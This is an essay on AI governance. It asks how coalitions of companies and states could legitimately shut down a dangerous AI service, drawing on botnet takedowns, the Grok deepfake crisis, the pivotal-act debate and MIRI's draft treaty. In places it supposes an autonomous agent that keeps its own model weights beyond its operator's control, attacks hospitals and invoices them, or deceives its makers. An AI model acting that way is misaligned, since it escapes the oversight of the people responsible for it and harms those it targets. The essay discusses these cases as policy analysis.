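This was the most precise of the operations, but it depended on each web shell being at a known place on a known server and having no defense against removal. An AI agent that could create new credentials or copy itself would be much harder to remove with a single command.

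### No-IP

Microsoft's attack on two families of malware in 2014 went badly wrong, even though a federal judge had approved it.

The malware's operators used No-IP, a Nevada company that lets people reach a home computer by a fixed name, or *hostname*, even when the computer's internet address changes. Most customers used their hostnames for things like security cameras and small websites. Richard Boscovich, a lawyer in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, wrote that Microsoft had detected the malware 7.4 million times in a year, and that No-IP had done too little despite repeated reports from security researchers.

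Microsoft applied to a court on 19 June without telling No-IP. On 26 June the judge gave Microsoft control of 23 of No-IP's domains, each with a great many hostnames. According to Techdirt's *Dangerous Ruling* (2014), the judge found good cause to believe that No-IP was negligently enabling the malware. Krebs on Security (2014) reported that No-IP's chief executive learned of the case at 7 a.m. on 30 June, when somebody knocked on his front door with the order.

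Microsoft was targeting 18,472 hostnames, according to CRN's *Microsoft Gives Back Some Domains Seized From No-IP.com*. Krebs cites a similar figure of more than 18,400 from the court filing, but No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014) gives 22,000. No-IP said that only a little over 2,000 of the targeted hostnames were still active. It first counted about four million hostnames that had gone offline, and later nearly five million. They belonged to 1.8 million customers.

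Microsoft cut off about 270 hostnames for every one it was trying to block. The damage estimates all come from No-IP, which had a reason to inflate them. Microsoft admitted only that "a number of" customers had lost service because of a technical error. But even if No-IP exaggerated tenfold, the great majority of the hostnames that went offline were harmless.

The judge had approved a plan for Microsoft to block the malicious hostnames and let all other traffic through, but Microsoft's servers couldn't cope with the billions of requests that No-IP normally handled each day. *Microsoft No-IP Takedown* (Ullrich, 2014) described the same problem at the time. Microsoft announced on the morning of 1 July that everything was working again, which No-IP says was false. Microsoft gave the domains back over the next two days, and the last customers came back online after nearly a week, according to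 *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown* (Lemos, 2014).

Some of the people harmed had probably never heard of the malware. No-IP (2014) quotes a customer, Jim Kippling, who lost access to the cameras he used to check on his elderly father.

The digital-rights group EFF condemned the seizure but agreed that the botnets had gone down and that the internet was better for it. But Microsoft had treated No-IP, a deployer that was at worst careless, as if it were malicious, and could probably have got the same result by phoning the company. When the two companies settled on 9 July, Microsoft accepted that No-IP had not knowingly helped the criminals and had acted immediately once it saw the evidence. Secrecy makes sense against a host that protects criminals, but Dmitri Alperovitch of the security company CrowdStrike told Krebs on Security that No-IP had always been responsive.

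The judge's approval was also weaker protection than it seemed. Only Microsoft had presented evidence, so the judge's agreement added little independent information. Microsoft's servers could not carry the traffic, and nobody seems to have tested beforehand whether they could.

The seizure received little review afterwards. At a Senate hearing two weeks later, Craig Spiezle of the Online Trust Alliance urged care about collateral damage, mistaken targets and privacy (Peters, 2014, *Senate Hearing Calls for Changes to Cybercrime Law*). The hearing's printed record, *Taking Down Botnets* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2014), notes that Boscovich, who was a witness, had not answered the committee's written questions despite several attempts to get a reply.

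### Grok

In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X found that its chatbot, Grok, would edit photographs to undress the people in them. Both X and Grok's developer, xAI, belong to Elon Musk. At the peak, Grok produced thousands of these images an hour, according to Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026). Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of sexual images of children at 23,000 or more. This is the clearest case so far of many outsiders trying to restrict a popular AI service against its deployer's wishes, though it involved people misusing the system rather than a loss of control.

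Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, describes this as the first time a state had intervened directly against Grok. Malaysia followed within a day and the Philippines on 16 January, as Venzon reported in *Philippines joins Malaysia and Indonesia in blocking Grok*.

Other governments investigated or made demands. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, wrote to X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. France widened an existing inquiry and raided X's Paris offices, while the European Commission ordered X to preserve its documents. Brazil's chief prosecutor gave X five days to stop the images. India demanded compliance reports, and California's attorney general told xAI to stop.

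X's suppliers might have had more reach than any of these governments. US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores, but Just Security's account mentions no removal. Removing the app would have made X harder to get in every country at once. But it wouldn't have stopped people who already had the app or used the website, and it would have affected people who wanted X only to read the news.

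In Britain, a court could have ordered payment companies and advertisers to drop X, or internet providers to block it. But Ofcom can ask for such an order only in the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). The European Commission eventually sent both app stores formal questions about "nudification" apps in general, but not until December 2026, according to Mejor Informado's *UE prohíbe deepfakes sexuales sin consentimiento y regula apps*.

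xAI responded by stopping Grok from making the images in countries where they were illegal. Malaysia and the Philippines had restored access by 26 January, according to ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026). Indonesia did so on 1 February, after X promised specific improvements in writing, in a report that APSN (2026), an Asia-Pacific news site, carried. The blocks therefore lasted between about ten days and three weeks. They also deprived people in those countries of Grok for homework, translation and everything else.

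It's hard to say how much the blocks contributed, because xAI was under pressure from many directions. The problem had not disappeared by June, when IBTimes UK published *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its investigation in October, and an EU ban on nudification apps took effect only in December.

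Just Security blames the weak response on missing infrastructure "rather than political will". No state could compel action beyond its own borders, and states had no channel for acting together quickly. The closest was a round-the-clock contact network under the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty, but only members can use it, and only for certain kinds of police cooperation. The article proposes that national AI safety institutes exchange data on cross-border incidents within 24 to 48 hours. It also proposes agreements obliging each government to respond with whatever powers its own law provides.

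Both ideas seem worthwhile, but they probably wouldn't have changed much in this case. The images were appearing publicly on X, so governments didn't need a hotline to find out about them. There was also little political will to act, at least in the United States, where xAI is based. City AM's *Ofcom investigation launched into Grok AI deepfakes on X* quotes Sarah Rogers, a US State Department official, accusing Britain of contemplating "a Russia-style X ban" over "bikini images". Musk said the British government wanted an excuse for censorship. A channel for joint action would have carried the American objection as quickly as other countries' complaints. An agreement made in advance might have bound the United States to act, but a government that expects to object has little reason to sign one.

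### How far the cases carry over

| Case | Time before outsiders acted | What stopped | Harm to bystanders | What remained or returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | Nearly 12 weeks from the first infections | Most new instructions from the author | A few websites, briefly | Millions of infected computers |
| Emotet | Nearly two years of investigation | The network's servers | None reported | The botnet, within ten months |
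| Exchange | Nearly five weeks from the joint warning | Hundreds of back doors | None reported | The flaws, on unrepaired servers |
| No-IP | 11 days from the court application | Two malware networks | 1.8 million customers offline | No return reported |
| Grok | About two weeks from the first wave of images | New images, in some countries | All Grok users in three countries | Sexualised images, months later |

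Five well-known cases are not a fair sample, since quiet successes and abandoned attempts get less attention. Still, none of these outsiders acted within hours of the danger appearing, and the hospitals on the Saturday night would need outsiders to act that quickly. Hugging Face moved much faster in July 2026, but it was defending its own servers and needed nobody's agreement.

Some of the delay is avoidable. The Conficker group spent its first weeks finding the right people and persuading ICANN to waive fees. It then extended its work from eight domain endings to more than a hundred in under three weeks. ICANN has since created a standing procedure for fee waivers. A coalition for AI emergencies could settle its contacts and procedures in advance, but it would still have to gather evidence about the particular system.

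A bigger difference is whether the system has lawful users. Nobody has a legitimate use for a botnet, so shutting one down does the public very little harm. Microsoft had earlier seized domains in its operations against the Zeus and Citadel botnets, and CircleID's *Senate Judiciary Committee Hearing on Botnet Takedowns* (2014) points out that ordinary users were not harmed because only the criminals were using those domains. At No-IP, Microsoft applied much the same method to a service where over 99% of the hostnames were legitimate.

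An AI service with millions of customers looks far more like No-IP than Emotet. *C* in the earlier decision rule is close to zero for a botnet but may be enormous for a popular model, as it was when the US government's order led Anthropic to withdraw two models from everyone. The good record of botnet takedowns is therefore reassuring only when outsiders can separate the dangerous operation from the service around it, as the FBI did on the Exchange servers.

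Botnet operators also don't defend themselves in court. Conficker's creator never argued that the worm was harmless, and no government spoke up for it. The deployer of an AI system is more likely to be a company with an address, lawyers and perhaps a friendly government, and it may sincerely believe the accusation is wrong. No-IP had a good answer to much of Microsoft's case, but the judge didn't hear it until millions of hostnames were offline. Musk disputed the motives of the governments pursuing Grok even though child sexual abuse material is illegal almost everywhere. Outsiders should expect more resistance when the harm is open to interpretation. For example, people may disagree about whether an agent that sends hospitals invoices for unrequested security work is extorting them.

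The technical method may not work against an autonomous AI agent either. Conficker and Emotet depended on orders from people, so defenders could take over the channels that carried those orders. An autonomous agent can choose its own next step. If it runs on rented machines with its own copy of the model weights, cutting it off from its operator might remove the last person able to restrain it. The closest equivalent to seizing a botnet's servers is the developer closing the agent's account, which would not stop an agent that has its own copy of the weights.

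## Who should be in the coalition, and how can it show a shared interest?

Most deployers will accuse outsiders who shut them down of having ulterior motives, as Musk did over Grok, and some of them will be right. A coalition that wants people to believe it acted for the common good has to give them facts they can check. No law or treaty lists those facts for AI emergencies, so the following questions are a proposal, based on existing arguments and on earlier shutdowns:

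- How many members voted for the action, and had they agreed on that number beforehand?
- How many of them examined records of their own?
- Are some members rivals of one another?
- Did anybody speak for the people who will bear the costs?
- Did anyone who would profit from the shutdown vote on it?

### Who should vote

A coalition's size is weak evidence by itself that the danger is real. Suppose the members are all competitors of the security firm whose agent is attacking hospitals. In the earlier examples, a disinterested member voted for action in 80% of real emergencies and 10% of false alarms, so its vote was eight times as likely when the danger was real. A competitor might vote for action in 95% of real emergencies but also in 60% of false alarms, because it would like the firm to disappear. Its vote is then only about 1.6 times as likely when the danger is real. Even if they decide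 independently, five such competitors are only about ten times as likely to vote unanimously for action when the danger is real, compared with 64 times for two disinterested members.

A vote for a shutdown is stronger evidence of danger when it goes against the voter's own interest. Suppose a company that earns money from the firm would vote to shut it down in 60% of real emergencies but only 2% of false alarms. Its vote for a shutdown would then be 30 times as likely in a real emergency as in a false alarm. One reluctant supplier's vote can easily be better evidence than the votes of five eager competitors. The competitors may be sincere, but it's easy to believe the worst about a rival's product.

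Members also have to be independent of one another. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, so a developer and its cloud company may share the same interest but have two votes. The coalition should disclose such ties and count closely linked companies as one member. The minimum standard of evidence requires two separate sets of records, and a member that has seen only someone else's records shouldn't count as a source for either set.

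Rivalry among the members is useful as long as they aren't all rivals of the target. The antivirus companies that fought Conficker competed with one another, and any of them could have exposed a member that used the operation to sell its products. Such a coalition is harder to form for AI, because nearly all the developers best able to judge a dangerous model compete with its maker. The coalition should therefore include at least one member that depends on the target, such as a large customer.

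The coalition should hear from the people its action would harm, but they shouldn't be able to veto it. The pharmacy's loss doesn't justify letting the attack on the hospitals continue. But a pharmacist could tell the cloud company what else is running on those machines, and perhaps ask for twenty minutes to save the day's orders. Microsoft might have avoided most of the damage at No-IP if someone from No-IP had been able to tell it how much traffic to expect. The coalition can't consult thousands of customers on a Saturday night, so it should appoint someone in advance to argue for them and propose less harmful measures.

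Excluding everyone who would profit from a shutdown is awkward because some of them are needed to carry it out. The cloud company sells a competing security agent, but nobody else can turn off the machines. It can still present its evidence, answer questions and carry out the decision, as long as it leaves before the vote. The hospitals can reasonably vote because they would gain only the safety that the shutdown is meant to provide. If too few members remain, the coalition needs substitutes it has already chosen, such as a university security team or an insurer. The drawback is that these substitutes may understand the system less well than the cloud company does.

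### Checking the interest

A well-chosen coalition can still act for private reasons, so the shared-interest test applies to the action itself. One check is whether parties with opposed interests would endorse it. The coalition should try to get at least one actual endorsement from somebody who stands to lose, such as the firm's main investor, because it's easy to imagine that any sensible person would agree. The Chinese registry's agreement to block Conficker's domain names was much better evidence of a common interest than another American antivirus company's support would have been.

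Members should also write down their reasons before they act, and those reasons should be ones they would be willing to publish once publication no longer helps an attacker. For example, they could publish that the agent is inside nine hospitals and the owner wants to wait until Monday, but not that the firm is taking their customers. People can find a respectable reason for almost anything, so the coalition should also publish enough of the evidence for others to test those reasons.

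A third check is whether the members would accept the same rule against themselves. They can show this by signing an agreement beforehand that lets the coalition shut down their own systems on the same evidence and by the same vote. A developer with millions of customers would think hard before signing, but a network provider that runs no AI agents would risk almost nothing, so its signature is weak evidence of its motives.

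Finally, members should give up what they would gain from stopping the system. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) deals with a similar problem between states, in which rivals fear that the United States will exploit its lead in AI. It describes several kinds of costly signals a state can send, some of which companies could use too. "Tying hands" means making a promise that is expensive to break. The cloud company could agree not to sell its security agent to the firm's clients for six months, and to pay a large penalty if it does. A "sunk cost" is paid up front, such as a contribution to a fund for compensating the pharmacy. Competition law may limit what rivals can promise one another about customers, but a promise to the coalition's independent members may be easier to defend.

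This check should require only that companies don't profit. They already have good reasons to leave an emergency to somebody else, and having to lose money to prove their sincerity would give them another. Some gains also can't be handed back. If the firm's reputation collapses, its clients will eventually buy from someone else, and the cloud company may still be selling security agents when they do.

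### The pivotal-act debate

Assembling such a coalition takes time, and some people have suggested that a single capable actor may have to act without one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made the best-known argument, which concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of what a human can. *Summary of “AGI Ruin”* explains that even if the first AGI shares human values, people could soon build others that don't. People might not be able to coordinate well enough to prevent this, but an AGI might be able to prevent it. Yudkowsky calls such a step a "pivotal act". His usual example is burning all the GPUs, the chips that most AI runs on, and he says he chose it to be frank about how frightening the act would be.

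Andrew Critch (2022), an AI researcher, argues in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* that merely planning to shut down every other project does harm. A company with such a plan has to hire people willing to hack, sabotage or threaten its competitors. Other institutions will stop cooperating with it, and as it grows, its own staff will begin to distrust one another. Competitors will hear about the plan from people who leave and will fear for their property and even their physical safety, so they will race harder and take more risks. If the company does build a powerful system, it will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop it. The system might also be deceiving its makers.

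Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to disable hardware in an emergency, for example with non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, in case an AGI leaks onto the internet or an irresponsible country builds one unsafely. He objects only to AGI developers planning to build these tools themselves. A developer that discovers an alarming capability can instead demonstrate it to neutral but influential outsiders, who can then help to regulate the technology.

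Two months later, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch described his alternative, a "pivotal process" spread across many institutions. Several states and companies might each contribute part of a worldwide network that detects rogue AI agents and disables the equipment they run on. He considers this safer because it wouldn't change the whole world at once, and easier because nobody would have reason to fear a sudden move by one group. But he admits it would involve many coordination problems, and he doesn't predict that humanity will solve them.

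Yudkowsky replied by asking who would run this network, how it would monitor every computer and what would happen to countries that refused to take part. He thought Critch's proposal sounded less frightening mainly because it was vaguer. Another reader asked what the network would do about a suspected rogue AI in China or Russia, since setting off a pulse there might amount to firing a missile.

Yudkowsky also thinks gentler measures would fail. In a passage Critch quotes, he argues that anything weak enough to be safe is too weak to stop everyone else. He says better public debate might be welcome, but another company would still destroy the world six months later, or an open-source project a year later. Other critics doubted that governments would act even on good evidence. In 2022 they pointed out that governments had long known about the dangers of gain-of-function research, which can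 make viruses more harmful, and hadn't banned it. A reader of Critch's first essay objected that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Critics also distinguished two meanings of "safer", since a slow process may be less likely to cause a disaster itself but more likely to leave time for somebody else to cause one.

Critch's argument about companies is more convincing. His predictions about distrust and racing are plausible, though they are his own judgement and don't come from a company that tried to disable its competitors. A developer with a secret plan to do so would also fail most of the checks for a shared interest. It couldn't publish the plan beforehand, it would presumably fight anyone who applied the same rule to it, and it would end up with the only working AGI. Burning the chips wouldn't be enough either, because governments would treat the developer as an enemy and could rebuild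 the factories unless it was able to resist every army in the world.

Yudkowsky is right that Critch's process is too vague to evaluate. Any coalition should be able to answer Yudkowsky's questions about who decides, how they monitor others and what happens to those who refuse.

The objection that shared processes are too weak matters less when the target is one running system. A pivotal act has to stop every dangerous AGI, including those not yet built. On the Saturday night, the outsiders only need to stop one agent, and three ordinary companies might together have enough power to do it. The objection that shared processes are too slow is more serious, as the slow start against Conficker suggests. But institutions can take years to build and test their separate parts and then use them within an hour, so Critch's process makes most sense as a way to prepare.

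### How much authority is enough?

William Saunders worked on safety at OpenAI for three years before resigning. His first principle in *Principles for the AGI Race* is to seek "as broad and legitimate authority for your decisions as is possible under the circumstances". Where the risk affects the whole world, he would ideally consult the public and people in other countries, and at a minimum people without a conflict of interest. He would be cautious even about those who worked hard to make a system safe, because they find it difficult to think critically about how it could go wrong.

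The word "legitimate" is vague, so it is more useful for a coalition to name the people whose agreement it needs than to call its authority legitimate. When a commenter complained that Critch's first essay used the word to blur several different claims, Critch agreed and wrote of "a broader base of consensual actors" instead.

Saunders accepts that secrecy and lack of time can limit consultation, but he doesn't think either always excuses skipping it. His main example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs without most of Congress knowing. He thinks somebody should have told Congress if there was serious doubt about whether it would approve. In his view, fear of leaks shouldn't be a "trump card", and people who want secrecy should be able to describe a specific threat based on current intelligence. They can also ask about hypothetical cases in advance without revealing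 anything secret.

Microsoft's action against No-IP would probably fail this standard. Microsoft had time to consult No-IP, and no public evidence suggests that No-IP would have warned the criminals. The coalition has no time to consult widely on the Saturday night, but months earlier it could have asked hospitals, cloud customers and regulators what they would want it to do about an agent like this one.

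Commenters objected that broad groups are often confused and settle for the least that all their members can accept, and that organisations answerable to the public may start managing their image instead of telling the truth. One commenter would have put more emphasis on informing people than on giving them authority. Saunders conceded that he may have been too idealistic, but still thought people should at least try to involve more people.

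He wrote mainly about companies deciding whether to build or release a risky system, and he worried more about the harm from acting than from not acting. That makes sense for building something that might kill everyone, since one can usually wait, but less sense for stopping an attack, because waiting can be just as irreversible. His principle is therefore more persuasive for writing a coalition's rules than for choosing who takes part in an emergency decision. He also wouldn't condone anyone sabotaging other countries' AI projects today, or anyone but a government doing so at any time.

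### Two coalitions of states

The halt that MIRI favours is meant to prevent superintelligence, AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted terms for a coalition led by the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Alex Amadori and others designed a coalition of middle powers that could start without either country. Both proposals aim to prevent future systems rather than stop one that is already running, but they differ on which countries have to agree.

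| | MIRI's coalition | The middle-power coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to join first | The United States and China | Countries with at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population |
| How it decides | The two leaders agree, and either can veto | Members agree in advance on a penalty for each breach |
| What it does to those outside | Restricts their access to AI chips, then sanctions them and, if necessary, disrupts their projects | Restricts trade with them, up to complete economic isolation, and claims a right of self-defence in extreme cases |

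Scher and colleagues insist that both superpowers take part, because a pause by the United States alone might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both paused but nobody else did, the next country might need a couple of years to catch up. Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10^24 computing operations. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, inspectors from the United States and China would both have to give written approval at the site.

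This design does very well on rivalry and independent evidence. The United States and China have strong reasons to catch each other cheating, and each would use its own intelligence services as well as the shared inspectors. They would also accept the same limits themselves and give up something valuable. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would lose its technological lead, that inspections might leak sensitive information, and that industry and financial markets would suffer.

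The agreement gives other countries little say. The two leaders form the Executive Council, which can expand, but other countries have no vote unless they get a seat. The Council may invite some of them to join its debates. Countries that refuse to sign could not own or operate the AI chips that the agreement covers. Other countries might also be suspicious of the leaders' motives. One reader of MIRI's essay about the coalition commented that the two could unite simply to keep AGI away from everyone further behind, even if they weren't worried about controlling it. To the governments of India or Brazil, that would look much like the cloud company voting to close a competing security firm.

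Requiring both leaders to agree could also paralyse the coalition in an emergency. The draft partly addresses this by letting the head of its technical body immediately tighten the training limits and certain other rules when delay would be a security risk. The change lasts thirty days unless the Council extends it. The technical body can also pause a monitored training run that shows worrying behaviour. Letting one official act briefly until the principals decide would be a good arrangement for companies too, though thirty days would be far too long to shut down a popular service.

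It is much less clear that the two countries would join. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) answers this doubt by listing enemies who united against a greater threat. The Western Allies fought beside the Soviet Union in the Second World War, China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to resist Japan, and the United States and Iran both fought the Islamic State in Iraq. The list shows that such coalitions are possible, but it leaves out cases where rivals failed to unite. These allies could also see the enemy's army. Even so, the Nationalists attacked a Communist force in 1941 while Japan still occupied much of China.

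MIRI acknowledges that AI is a less clear and less external threat than an invasion, but expects the threat to become clearer. It also says that coalitions last only as long as the threat does. That would suit an emergency coalition, which ought to dissolve when the danger ends, but it is a problem for a halt that might have to last decades. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) questions whether states would accept the necessary monitoring. It adds that better algorithms will probably let people eventually build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would weaken either coalition.

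Under the middle powers' plan, these countries would form a coalition without waiting for the superpowers. The plan is based on the fact that middle powers can't win a race to superintelligence and would probably lose their independence to whoever did. Members would limit exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them. Staying outside would become less attractive as the coalition grew, until one superpower preferred to join and the other was isolated.

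The import limits are fairly convincing evidence of sincerity, because members would be giving up some of the best AI services in the world. Their willingness to ban superintelligence at home is weaker evidence, since most of them couldn't build it. Their fear of superintelligence may be sincere, but they aren't disinterested judges, because they would also gain from a halt that stopped the United States and China from pulling further ahead.

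The starting threshold measures size, not independence or control over AI. The European Union and India together would roughly meet it, but if India then left in return for a trade deal with the United States, the coalition's share of the world's population would drop from about 23% to less than 6%. The most damaging objection to the plan is that, although members are supposed to share the burden of retaliation, the United States or China can threaten them one at a time and offer each good terms for leaving. The first to leave would probably get the best terms.

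One of the plan's authors conceded that the first version hadn't dealt with this, and suggested heavy penalties for members who leave. Such penalties might hold the coalition together, but they would also make countries more reluctant to join. The author also said that members' leaders must be so convinced of the danger that no offer would tempt them. That would help, though voters can replace those leaders.

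Other evidence suggests the pressure would be hard to resist. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that reliance on American or Chinese AI could gradually limit countries' choices in areas from defence to health, even if they remain formally sovereign. A government would be easy to bribe if it agreed with a 2026 article from the research group Forethought, which recommends almost the reverse of the coalition. The article expects American companies to develop superintelligence, and advises countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to help the United States beat China and use that help as leverage.

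Middle powers have already led one international process on AI, a series of summits on its military use known as REAIM. RSIS (2026) reports that more than 50 countries endorsed the first summit's declaration in 2023 and more than 60 endorsed the second in 2024, but only 40 had endorsed the third by late February 2026. The third was the first that neither the United States nor China supported. RSIS doesn't conclude that the process has lost its relevance, and these figures don't prove that either superpower pressed others to stay away. But at least a third of the second declaration's supporters had not endorsed the third, even though endorsing a declaration is a far smaller commitment than cutting off trade in AI.

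Middle powers are also poorly placed to stop a system that is already running, because trade restrictions can slow down a country's next model but can't shut off a running agent. The United States and China have direct authority over most of the leading developers and many of the largest data centres. Middle powers might therefore achieve more by bargaining together for seats on a council like MIRI's, where they could speak for the countries that would bear the consequences. However, the draft would give every new member a veto, so ten more seats could make decisions almost impossible. Majority voting would solve that problem, but neither superpower is likely to accept it.

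## What should a limited mandate allow and forbid?

A limited mandate is meant to keep a coalition, even one with the right members, from going too far once it has started. On the Saturday night, for example, the three companies might disconnect the agent attacking hospitals, then keep the whole security firm offline for a month because nobody trusts its owner.

No law or treaty sets out all the terms below for an AI shutdown. The terms on danger, means and stopping have precedents in existing texts, while those on restoration and compensation are mostly proposals.

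### The terms

A mandate should start by describing the danger as something people can observe. Members should write "The agent is breaking into hospital networks" rather than "The firm's AI is unsafe," because the hospitals can tell when the break-ins stop, while the firm's AI could remain unsafe for years.

The mandate also has to name the particular machines it targets. The FBI's 2021 operation on Exchange servers did little harm partly because it covered only certain web shells at known locations. In the Saturday night case, the agent shares a cloud account with the pharmacy's ordering system, so naming the whole account would be too broad. Because an agent can move, the company on duty should be able to add a machine to the mandate when two members have records of the same agent running there.

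Members then list the only means they may use. They might allow themselves to suspend accounts, disconnect machines and block traffic, but not to delete the firm's software or search its clients' files. They choose the least disruptive measure on the list that will work, and write down why they rejected each milder one. In an emergency, one sentence for each is enough.

A mandate needs both a time limit and conditions that would end the measure sooner. The time limit applies even if people still disagree about whether the danger is over. The deployer should be able to meet the conditions, for example by removing the agent, because otherwise it has little reason to cooperate.

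Both sides will need evidence afterwards. Disconnecting a machine from the network preserves the contents of its working memory, which cutting the power would erase. The FBI kept a copy of each web shell it deleted. Someone outside the coalition should also hold a copy of the evidence, because members may be tempted to get rid of anything that embarrasses them.

Before a coalition disconnects anything, it should decide who will reconnect what, and in which order, because some of No-IP's customers were still offline after Microsoft had returned the domains.

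Compensation corrects a moral flaw in the earlier decision rule, which ignores who bears the losses. The pharmacy did nothing wrong, so it should recover its losses even if the shutdown was justified. The firm should recover its losses only if the danger turns out not to have been real. But a company that expects to pay compensation for its own mistakes has one more reason to leave the emergency to others. Members can avoid this problem by paying into a common fund every year, since their contributions then don't depend on how they vote.

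Finally, people who didn't vote on the action and don't depend on anyone who did should review it. They need the power to end the shutdown and order compensation, because a critical report alone won't reopen a pharmacy that the shutdown closed.

### Article XII of MIRI's draft

The most detailed draft of such limits is Article XII, "Protective Actions", of Scher and colleagues' draft agreement to prevent superintelligence, which is written for states. Whether international law permits pre-emptive force is a separate question, but the article's limits are worth examining even for companies that will never use force.

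A member state may act without a prior vote when there is credible evidence that somebody is developing or deploying superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or intends to do so imminently. It may sabotage the project by hacking, seize the chips, or destroy them by military action, as long as the action is necessary and proportionate. The article doesn't define "credible". The minimum standard of evidence proposed earlier is stricter, because intention alone would not meet it.

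The acting state may use force only after trying trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". It must also minimise harm to civilians and essential services, but only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", so the mission could take priority over protecting a service such as a pharmacy.

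The article's strongest part is its list of forbidden purposes. A state may not use a protective action as a pretext for taking territory, changing a regime, extracting resources or pursuing broader military aims, and it may not annex or permanently occupy territory. This turns the shared-interest test into a list that others can check. A similar list for companies could forbid them to take the target firm's clients, buy the firm cheaply, copy its software or settle an old dispute.

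When the attack starts, or as soon as security permits, the acting state has to publish a statement that explains the protective purpose, identifies the activities and assets under attack, and promises to stop once specified conditions are met. The statement doesn't have to include evidence, so other countries would learn what the state was attacking without being able to judge whether the attack was justified.

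The action ends when the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ceased, when somebody verifies that the owner has surrendered the chips or that they no longer exist, or when the acting state decides that the threat has abated. The Executive Council then reviews whether the action was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted. If it wasn't, the Council can impose extra monitoring on the acting state, require it to give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. In return, the other members promise not to retaliate against an action that respects these limits.

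Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements often leave the use of force implicit. They spell it out because their agreement depends on the threat of force, and because explicit rules may help prevent misuse. That is sensible, but a government that wants to use force could also cite the rules as a pretext.

### What changed between the versions

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains almost the same Article XII, with practically identical grounds for acting, forbidden purposes, public statement and ending conditions. The website's draft is probably older, since the report still mentions an "International Superintelligence Agency" that only the website's draft creates.

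The big change is in who conducts the review. On the website, the Executive Council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries. It decides by majority and reports its review to a conference of all member states. In the report, the Council initially consists of the United States and China, all "proactive" decisions require consensus, and there is no conference to report to.

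Eight countries could therefore find against the United States under the website's draft, while the United States could probably block such a finding under the report's. Scher and colleagues don't define "proactive", so it's unclear whether the word covers a decision to condemn a past action, and two nuclear powers are unlikely to settle a dispute by debating its meaning. The smaller council may be easier to set up, but it would be much worse at reviewing past actions.

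Most of the other changes are in the wording. The website's draft has a body called "AIAI" verify that the threat has ended, which appears to be a drafting error. In the report, the coalition does this. The report also replaces most uses of "shall" with the present tense, so parties "minimize" collateral harm instead of "shall minimize" it.

The word "should" is in both versions of Article XII, and it matters more than the wording that changed. It appears only in the rule that force should be a last resort. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, written by someone whose team negotiated security agreements with companies for the US government, advises against "should" because nobody can prove a breach of it.

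### Who decides when to stop?

Any of the three events is enough to end the action, so letting the acting state declare the threat over can only shorten it, and nobody should need permission to stop. The problem arises when the acting state wants to continue. The coalition could certify that the danger had passed, but any Council member can veto the decisions of the coalition's technical body. If the United States were the attacker, it could veto the certification and keep going until it chose to stop or there was nothing left to destroy.

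The best fix is an automatic time limit. Every protective action could lapse after a few days unless members other than the acting state voted to renew it. The draft sets no time limit on military operations, even though it already gives emergency changes to its training limits, a much milder measure, only thirty days.

This fix might end an action too early, though it wouldn't delay the start of one. With only two countries on the Council, China alone could also decide whether an American operation continued, even one against a Chinese laboratory. So the time limit requires a larger council, or at least a few members with no stake in the dispute.

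### When everything is an emergency

The emergency exception could easily make the last-resort rule meaningless. Article XII refers to the "scale and speed" of the threat from superintelligence, so a state could call almost any project time-sensitive. Scher and colleagues are stricter in their commentary than in the article, writing that military action should come only after all other diplomacy has failed. MIRI's 2026 summary instead permits force "in emergencies or after exhausting the alternatives", and a government that wanted to act quickly would cite it.

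The draft does offer an alternative to immediate force. A country that suspects another member of a breach can demand an explanation. The other country must acknowledge the demand within 36 hours and provide the explanation within five days, which would be far too slow for the hospitals. Scher and colleagues hope the process is fast enough that states will wait for a ruling, but they accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it considers necessary for its security.

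A better rule would require anyone who wants to skip the milder measures to state what harm will occur before those measures could work. One member with no stake in the outcome would then have to confirm that claim, perhaps within an hour. Whether an hour is too long depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

Suppose there is an even chance that the agent in the earlier example would do $10 billion of damage. Suppose the check catches 80% of false alarms and never rejects a real one. If a shutdown costs $200 million, the check saves an average of 0.5 × 0.8 × $200 million, or $80 million. But each percentage point of the damage that becomes unavoidable during the delay costs an average of $50 million, so the check is worthwhile only if the delay makes less than 1.6% of the damage unavoidable. If a shutdown costs $1.7 billion, that limit rises to 13.6%.

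A coalition should immediately start measures that cause little disruption and review them afterwards, but it should review the most disruptive measures before starting them unless the harm is growing very quickly.

### Reviewing what nobody can undo

The Council's review comes after the action and has no deadline. If it finds that the acting state bombed the wrong building, sanctions may discourage the next mistake but won't undo the damage. Article XII also has no clause on preserving evidence, restoring services or compensating anyone. Destroying the chips is one of the events that end an action, and it might also destroy the only proof of what they were doing. The reviewers could then be unable to tell whether the original evidence was right.

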